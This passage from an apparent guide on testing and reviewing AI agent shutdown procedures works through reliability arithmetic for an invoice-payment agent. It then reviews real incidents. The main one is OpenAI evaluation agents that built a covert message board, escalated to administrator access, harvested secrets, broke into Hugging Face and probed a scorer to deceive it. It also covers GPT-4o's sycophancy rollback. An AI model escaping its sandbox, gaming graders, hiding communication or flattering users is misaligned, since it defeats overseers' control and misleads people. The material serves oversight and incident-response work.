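The company can use this to decide whether more tests are worth their cost. Suppose it needs to stop the system twice a year, a failed stop costs $100,000, and a test costs $2,000. It would expect an average of 0.2 failed stops a year with yearly tests and 0.05 with quarterly tests. The three extra tests would cost $6,000 a year and reduce expected losses by $15,000 a year. If one failed stop could bankrupt the company, it should test more often than these averages alone would justify.

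The formula assumes that a test finds every hidden failure and that engineers repair it immediately. A quick test might find only 80 percent. If the company runs the quick test every quarter and a full stop once a year to find the rest, the average chance of a broken stop is

0.8 × 0.2 × 0.25 / 2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 / 2 = 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04

The failures that the quick test can't find are only a fifth of the total, but they account for half the risk because they stay hidden for longer.

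The company also needs a basis for its assumed rate of 0.2 hidden failures a year. Makers of industrial valves have records of thousands of valves, but the invoice company has only one agent. A year without a hidden failure doesn't help much, because the equivalent of the 3/*n* rule for time still gives an upper bound of about three failures a year, fifteen times the assumed rate. Until the company has better data, it should also calculate the test interval with a pessimistic rate and see whether the decision changes.

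### Two stop paths with a shared weakness

A second stop path seems to solve much of this problem. If the pause command and key revocation each failed 5 percent of the time, and their failures were independent, both would fail in 0.25 percent of emergencies (0.05 × 0.05).

But some causes can disable both. At the Salem nuclear plant, the same poor maintenance put two circuit breakers out of action at once. Engineers often estimate this effect with a shared-cause fraction, β, which is the share of each path's failures that come from a cause affecting both paths. The chance that both fail is then approximately

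β × *p* + [(1 − β) × *p*]²

where *p* is the failure rate of each path. With β at 10 percent, this gives

0.1 × 0.05 + (0.9 × 0.05)² = 0.005 + 0.002 = 0.007

or about 0.7 percent, nearly three times the independent figure. Most of that comes from the shared causes. A third path with the same weakness would reduce it only to about 0.5 percent, but if engineers could cut the shared-cause fraction to 2 percent, two paths would reach 0.34 percent.

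No one has published a shared-cause fraction for AI systems that the company could copy, but the company can look for shared causes directly. The reviewer lists everything each path needs, such as a login, a network and a particular employee, and marks anything that more than one path needs. If both the pause and the revocation page use the company's login service, an engineer can block that service for one test account and try both. If neither works, only the phone call to the bank is an independent backup.

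Two identical tests on the same day can also create a shared failure. If an engineer forgets to restore a setting after testing the pause, she may make the same mistake an hour later with the keys. Having different people test the two paths in different weeks is safer.

### When the agent changes every week

All of these calculations treat the system as if it stayed the same while people collected evidence about it. A weekly release breaks each of them in a different way:

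| Method | What has to stay the same | What a weekly release can do |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-recapture | The set of gaps that both reviewers could find | Remove some gaps and add others between the two reviews |
| The 3/*n* bound | The chance that a test fails | Make last month's passes irrelevant to this month's stop |
| Proof-test interval | A steady rate of hidden failures | Cause failures on release days |
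| Shared-cause fraction | The parts that both stop paths use | Send both paths through the same service |

Testing on a fixed schedule makes sense for a valve that slowly corrodes, but an agent's stop is more likely to break because somebody changed something. Suppose a company makes 52 releases a year and one release in 260 breaks the stop, which is an average of one failure every five years. A quarterly test might leave that failure hidden for up to three months, but testing each release before it goes live could catch it before it does any harm.

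The weekly schedule also limits how much evidence the company can collect. If it runs six tests on each version and starts counting again with every release, it can never get a bound below 39 percent. It can do better by keeping the stop path separate from the parts that change often. A new model doesn't alter the way the bank suspends a key, so earlier tests of that step are still useful, provided the new model doesn't increase the load. The engineers should compare the stop path's files and settings with those they tested to confirm that it hasn't changed.

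### Which gaps block deployment

The company should write its rule for launching the agent before the reviewer reports, because by the time the report arrives, people will have plans that depend on the answer. The rule shouldn't be a maximum number of gaps, since ten misspelled button names matter less than one missing permission. It also shouldn't rely on a score that multiplies severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Shebl and colleagues object that these scales only rank failures, so multiplying the ratings has no clear meaning. The two hospital teams had also given their failures very different scores.

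A better rule is that a gap blocks the launch if it could prevent an authorised person from stopping the agent, let the agent start again without permission, or make staff believe it has stopped when it hasn't. For the six gaps in the findings log, this would lead to the following decisions:

| Gap | Decision |
|---|---|
| The duty officer can't pause all sessions | Blocks the launch |
| Paused sessions resume after an hour | Blocks the launch |
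| A pause can leave a payment unrecorded | May remain for 30 days if nobody pays an invoice by hand before comparing the accounts with the bank's record |
| Staff watch for ten minutes, but a queue retries after fifteen | Blocks the launch |
| The shift engineer's number is out of date | Blocks the launch, because he is the only backup |
| The text says "pause", but the button says "suspend" | Doesn't block the launch; correct it in the next edition |

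Missing evidence should block the launch as well. If the company has never run a full stop on the live system, the finance director can't treat the lack of failures as a good result.

The finance director, who signs for accepted risks, could let the third gap remain for 30 days. She could accept risks up to a fixed amount, and larger ones would go to the board. The head of the payments team shouldn't be able to sign in her place, because he or she wants the agent to start on time and may not have to answer for the loss. The finance director's written acceptance should state the worst loss she thinks plausible, the temporary measure that limits it, and the date the acceptance expires. It should lapse early if a release affects the gap. The board should decide on any renewal, because otherwise the company may renew the same 30 days for years.

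She can accept only the company's own losses. If a faulty stop could leave suppliers unpaid, they have an interest in the decision too, and the company should at least cover their costs. A frontier developer has a much harder problem, because most of the harm from a failed stop could fall on people who have no contract with it. Its executives are poorly placed to accept that risk for everyone else. A regulator would be a better choice if the law gave it the power to refuse.

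### Confirming a repair

Before a gap is closed, someone other than the engineer who fixed it should repeat the test that revealed it, first on the old version and then on the repaired one. If the old version passes, the test isn't detecting the fault, so a pass on the repaired version doesn't show that the fix worked.

The number of repetitions needed depends on how often the fault used to appear. Pausing one session reveals the unrecorded payment only 10 percent of the time, so the engineer would need 29 clean tests to reduce the chance of missing a fault that is still there to below 5 percent (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If she pauses all 40 busy sessions, which reveals the fault 98.5 percent of the time, one clean test is reasonably convincing.

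She should also test what the repair might have affected. For example, if each session now waits for its payment to be recorded before it pauses, pausing takes longer. The company has to check that all 40 sessions still stop within 30 seconds, and that a session doesn't wait forever if the accounting program is down.

When the company corrects the written procedure, it needs to test the new version with people. If it lengthens the observation period from ten minutes to twenty, the next duty officer to run a drill should get only the new page, without explanation. This tests whether she watches for the full twenty minutes or stops after ten out of habit.

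### Changes that force a new test

The company can't repeat every test each week, and it doesn't have to. It can decide in advance which change requires which test, and refuse to put the change into service until somebody has run it:

| Change | What it may break | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions for the old one | The agent may work faster, start other agents or leave different tasks unfinished | Pause all sessions at twice the expected load, then look for residual activity |
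| New tool or outside service | Work may continue in a place the procedure doesn't mention | Put a marked item in the new service, stop the agent and see what happens to it |
| New credential or wider permission | The agent may keep access after staff revoke the listed keys | Revoke the new key while a session is using it |
| New scheduler or queue settings | Paused sessions may resume, or retries may outlast the observation period | Pause all sessions and watch for longer than the longest delay |
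| New staff rota, role or telephone system | Nobody on duty may have the authority, login or number | Call the backup at night, and have each new duty officer pause the test copy with her own login |
| Load above the level already tested | Stop commands or payments may wait in a queue | Repeat the test at twice the new peak |

A supplier may also update the model behind the agent without telling its customers, and the company then won't know to repeat the first test. The company can ask the supplier to keep a fixed version available and give notice before replacing it. If the supplier refuses, the company should run the full 40-session test on a regular schedule, as though the model changed every week.

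Staff changes are easy to overlook because they don't appear in the software's release notes. Suppose three of the six duty officers are replaced within a year, one at a time. No single change seems to justify a drill, but by the end of the year half the people who might have to stop the agent have never practised. The company could require a drill whenever a third of the duty officers have joined since the last drill.

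Small technical changes can add up in the same way. The company therefore needs to set a maximum time between tests, such as three months between full stops of the live system, even if no single change has required a test.

Sometimes the company will need to use a change before it can test it, for instance when an attacker is exploiting a weakness that a new version would fix. The engineers could then run the new version in one session, with a key that can pay only the suppliers on the urgent list, and keep the other 39 sessions paused until the test is complete. One session can still send up to 180 payments an hour, so the finance director should set a time limit on the exception when she approves it.

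## Reviewing a real shutdown afterwards

The invoice company may eventually have to stop its agent because of a real fault, and it can then learn things that a drill wouldn't have shown. Nobody knows at first how far a real fault reaches, whereas in a drill the reviewer chooses the fault and knows when the drill is over. Staff may have to search for remaining activity for days while people who depend on the agent ask when they can use it again.

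The reviewer saves the logs, rebuilds the timeline, and divides the time it took to stop the system into detection, decision and execution. She compares what people did with the written procedure and publishes as much as she safely can. Because she knows how the incident ended, an alert that staff dismissed two weeks earlier will look like an obvious warning. To judge the dismissal fairly, she should look up the other alerts they handled that month. If they closed forty similar alerts and thirty-nine were harmless, the alert's trigger probably needs more attention than the person who dismissed the real warning.

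The best documented case is OpenAI's response in July 2026, after agents it was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives some of the times to the minute. The report is the company's own account, and it is the only account of most of the response.

### Saving the evidence

Like restarts, repairs can destroy evidence, so the reviewer has to copy the logs first. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff investigated an outage of Artifactory, an internal service that supplied the agents with software packages. They took it offline, preserved its storage and replaced it with a rebuilt version. The rebuild wiped a message board that the agents had improvised inside the service, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary of the incident. Without the preserved storage, responders might have lost those messages.

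On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Logs can also be wrong. The main outside review is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with the AI safety group Redwood Research. It estimates that about 7 percent of the agents' transcripts contained some false entries, where the recorded command was not the one that ran. All the cases it found were small experiments by the agents. By 19 July, agents also had enough access to alter the message board's records, which OpenAI copied a day later. The reviewers think it unlikely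 that the agents did so but can't rule it out.

The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the reviewers estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. An organisation can avoid this work by setting up its logs before an incident to record the time of every action on one clock.

### The signals before 19 July

A timeline should record what each group of staff knew as well as what the system did. At OpenAI, several people had seen parts of the problem before the breach:

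| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | OpenAI reports no stop |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to a cybersecurity evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| 5 July | The outage led responders to signs that someone had gained administrator access to Artifactory | They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
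| 7 July | No new signal reported | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed |

Monitoring worked on 27 June, and responders found the message board eight days before the July response. But this information did not reach the leaders of that response, to whom the board and its significance "were not apparent".

The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from evaluation runs that OpenAI started on or after 7 July. Stopping the earlier run on 27 June would therefore have helped prevent the breach only if the company had also refused to start new runs until it understood what had happened. The decision to resume on 7 July may have mattered more. Staff had repaired the weaknesses they had found, but agents found others and reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, at most about a day after the restart.

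OpenAI's technical report says these signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. The summary, published the same day, says they "should have", which is an admission of fault. Neither document explains why the on-call staff let the evaluation continue. If the procedure at the time allowed them to stop it but didn't require them to, they may have followed it correctly.

### From the alert to the last checkpoint

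At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of Artifactory's access rights. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37. If the breach began when agents first obtained secrets from a Hugging Face server, OpenAI's time to stop divides roughly like this:

| Part | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 11 July, 04:38: first secrets obtained | 19 July, 12:03: alert | 8 days 7 hours |
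| Decision | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, 17:37: staff begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| Execution | 19 July, 17:37 | 29 July: staff shut down the last known copy | 9 to 10 days |

The total is about 18 days, but it depends heavily on the starting point, which a reviewer should always state. Detection would take 11 and a half days if she counted from the agents' return to the internet on 8 July, and almost 54 days if she counted from 26 May, the date of the first forbidden internet access in the technical report's timeline.

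Even eight days is a generous figure, because the alert concerned OpenAI's own systems and the company didn't connect it with Hugging Face until the next day. OpenAI's stop did not end the attack on Hugging Face, which had already cut off the agents on 13 July. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely source seven days later, on 20 July. Perez's four days match the interval between Hugging Face's public announcement on 16 July and this identification. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer asking whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data.

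In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That was true of the activity on OpenAI's own systems. But Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, emphasises that the company didn't know about the breach of Hugging Face until a week after it happened.

The five and a half hours between the alert and the first stops gave the agents time to do harm. By 14:43, agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from the cloud storage where OpenAI keeps them, and at 16:48 one created a new administrator account. The technical report describes the evaluations as stopped "shortly after" staff investigated the alert, but readers need the times at the end of the document to judge that phrase. The report doesn't record when somebody gave the order to stop, so staff may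 have decided sooner and spent the rest of the five and a half hours carrying it out.

The responders stopped the evaluation quickly once they had begun, but stopping the model behind most of the agents took much longer. In the first hours of 20 July, they ended six programs that agents had started, disabled 311 storage areas used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts. The same day, they blocked all launches of the evaluation and cut the research environment's outbound network access.

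### What "shut down" can have meant on 23 July

The technical report says that by 23 July all workloads involving this family of research models "were reported shut down" and the models' weights locked. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference (using a trained model to produce output) related to the model and to models derived from it. On 29 July, staff found and shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from the same family.

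If everything had ended by the 23rd, OpenAI should have had nothing from that family left to stop. The published dates allow several explanations:

| What "shut down" may have meant | How it fits the later dates |
|---|---|
| Staff had ended every workload on their list | The list missed the checkpoint that they found on the 29th |
| Staff had ended evaluations and other research jobs, but not all training | OpenAI still had training to stop on the 25th |
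| Staff had stopped the original models, but not those derived from them | This explains only part of the action on the 25th, which also covered the original model |
| Staff had locked the stored weights | Servers that had already loaded a copy could keep running it |
| Staff had ended all the work they knew of, and on the 25th OpenAI banned any more | Only the missed checkpoint contradicts the report of the 23rd |

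More than one of these may be true. The first is almost certainly part of the explanation, because the missed checkpoint belonged to the family that staff had reported as shut down. OpenAI calls it "low-traffic", which suggests it was still receiving some requests. The company hasn't disclosed how many, who sent them, or whether any arrived after the 23rd. Nothing published suggests this checkpoint did any harm.

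On 28 July, OpenAI told the public that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. Staff found the other checkpoint the next day. The statement may have been accurate about the model it described, but a reader could easily have concluded that the whole family of models was off. Zhu and Wang's third possible answer after a stop, that there is not enough evidence to tell, would have been right on both 23 and 28 July.

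Engineers could look for an unlisted copy by searching the servers for any process that has loaded weights from the family, and by searching the network records for requests to it. The invoice company's reviewer uses a similar method, tracing payments back to unlisted keys.

### Comparing the response with the written procedure

Reviewers inside OpenAI can compare each step with the company's AI Safety Incident Response Plan, but outsiders can't because OpenAI hasn't published the version in force in July. The company's planned changes indicate where the plan was weak. OpenAI is writing triggers based on severity, naming the teams that must respond, and clarifying who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart.

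When the report came out, OpenAI was also developing tools to find and halt evaluations by workload, agent or task across the whole company, which suggests that responders had no such tools in July. Another system under development would end an evaluation automatically if the people it pages don't answer promptly.

After the incident, OpenAI ran its current monitoring on the records and estimated that it would have paged staff more than a day before the breach. The monitor reads the agents' written reasoning, and it didn't cover these evaluations in July. OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to make the monitor better at catching this kind of behaviour. The company doesn't report how many false alarms the monitor would have raised in the same weeks.

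Even if the estimate is right, staff would still have had to act on the page. A page sent exactly 24 hours before the breach would have arrived at 04:38 on 10 July. If staff had then taken as long as they did on 19 July, they would have begun stopping runs at 10:12, more than 18 hours before the breach. If they had judged the page as their colleagues judged the alert of 27 June, they wouldn't have stopped anything. The 30-minute rule makes the second outcome less likely, but a review of past records can't show how people would have responded.

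### The review by METR and Redwood Research

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the period under review as 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the reviewers examined dated from 7 July or later.

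The period therefore ended six days before the alert that led to the shutdown. The review didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards, investigation or planned repairs, and the reviewers didn't see the company's technical report before publication. The two reports appeared on the same day, but the outside report can't be used to confirm how OpenAI stopped its agents. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but didn't specify whether these included the shutdown dates.

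The review had unusually good access within its scope. The reviewers received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They also spoke with nine researchers. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model, which the company had deactivated.

The reviewers' experience is a good argument for allowing return visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit and selected about 285 transcripts for it by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts. They revised their report substantially as a result. The three reviewers had far too much text to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents for much of the analysis. One of these agents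 left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers didn't notice for some time.

On 21 July, OpenAI first said that the models had broken into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. The reviewers found instead that the agents could already produce the answers and were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. OpenAI's August summary also describes the agents' concern with the scorer. This affects future triggers because a monitor that checks only for stolen answers could miss an agent that is studying the scorer.

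OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the review. In return, the reviewers could state at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without noting the removal in the text. They wrote that it hadn't. Other organisations could copy this arrangement, because it protects secrets while letting readers know how much they are missing. METR acknowledges that it worried about discouraging developers from inviting outside reviewers after future incidents, and that this influenced some of its drafting and editing choices, but it stands by its conclusions.

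According to The Decoder, METR wants future investigators to also be able to search training data for similar incidents, which would show whether the behaviour had appeared before.

The two reports don't explain who ordered the stop on 19 July, or how staff overlooked the last checkpoint and later found it. Forlini adds that OpenAI didn't publish the exact instructions it gave the agents. A company may have good reasons to withhold passwords, unrepaired weaknesses and employees' names. It could still publish the time of each decision, the role of the person who made it, and the evidence that persuaded staff the activity had ended.

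### A correction that took four days

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. According to the company's account, published that May, it finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. Late that day, staff changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

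Detection therefore took about two days, and the whole correction about four. The company had a smaller, temporary correction available, so it could act faster than a full rollback allowed. Neither the temporary correction nor the rollback could undo the effects of advice that people had already followed.

This incident had an early signal too. Some expert testers felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead because its other tests and user trials looked good. A reviewer would ask what a tester would have to report for the company to delay a release.

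### A stop that reached everyone

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US order to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirms that the company withdrew both models from everyone. Anthropic objected to the order but complied.

Accounts differ on why the stop was so broad. Perez and a legal article on Mondaq both say that Anthropic lacked the means to separate US users from others. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says only that the company disabled access for everyone instead of trying to sort users by nationality. Anthropic's own statement says the reason was to ensure compliance and doesn't mention a technical obstacle, so the primary source confirms how far the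 stop reached but not that a narrower one was impossible.

The statement also doesn't give the time the last customer lost access, so outsiders can't calculate how long the stop took. The length of the interruption is clearer. On 30 June, Anthropic announced that the government had lifted the controls and that the company would start restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 1 July, 19 days after the order, Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reported that Fable 5 was available again worldwide.

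During those 19 days, Greenberg Traurig advised customers to look for programs that could still reach a suspended model under another name, through a backup rule or through another supplier. The Mondaq article gives the example of an accountancy firm whose AI agent signs up new clients. The firm might manage without the agent for a few days, but an interruption of weeks or months could be disastrous.

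### Findings that should change the procedure

A review is useful only if its findings change the procedure and somebody tests the changes. These are the main ones from the three incidents:

| What happened | Change to the procedure | Test of the change |
|---|---|---|
| On-call staff let an evaluation continue, and later responders didn't know what they had found | Anyone who decides against a stop records the reason, and the next related alert brings up that record | Give two shifts related alerts a week apart and see whether the second finds the first one's notes |
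| Evaluations resumed two days after an incident that staff only partly understood | Nobody approves a restart until someone who didn't make the repairs has looked for other ways to cause the same harm | Leave a second, harmless weakness in a test copy and see whether she finds it |
| More than five hours passed between a serious alert and the first stop | Staff pause the activity while they investigate | Time the pause in an unannounced drill |
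| Staff reported a family of models as shut down but had missed a checkpoint | "Shut down" requires a search of the servers and network records, as well as a completed list | Start a marked, harmless copy under another name before a drill |
| A rollback took about a day | The procedure gives the measured rollback time and a faster temporary correction | Time both on a test copy at the normal load |
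| A stop meant for some users reached all of them | The procedure lists the groups that staff can block separately | Block one test group and check that everyone else still has access |

The invoice company could start with the marked copy, which costs little and tests the claim that is easiest to get wrong.
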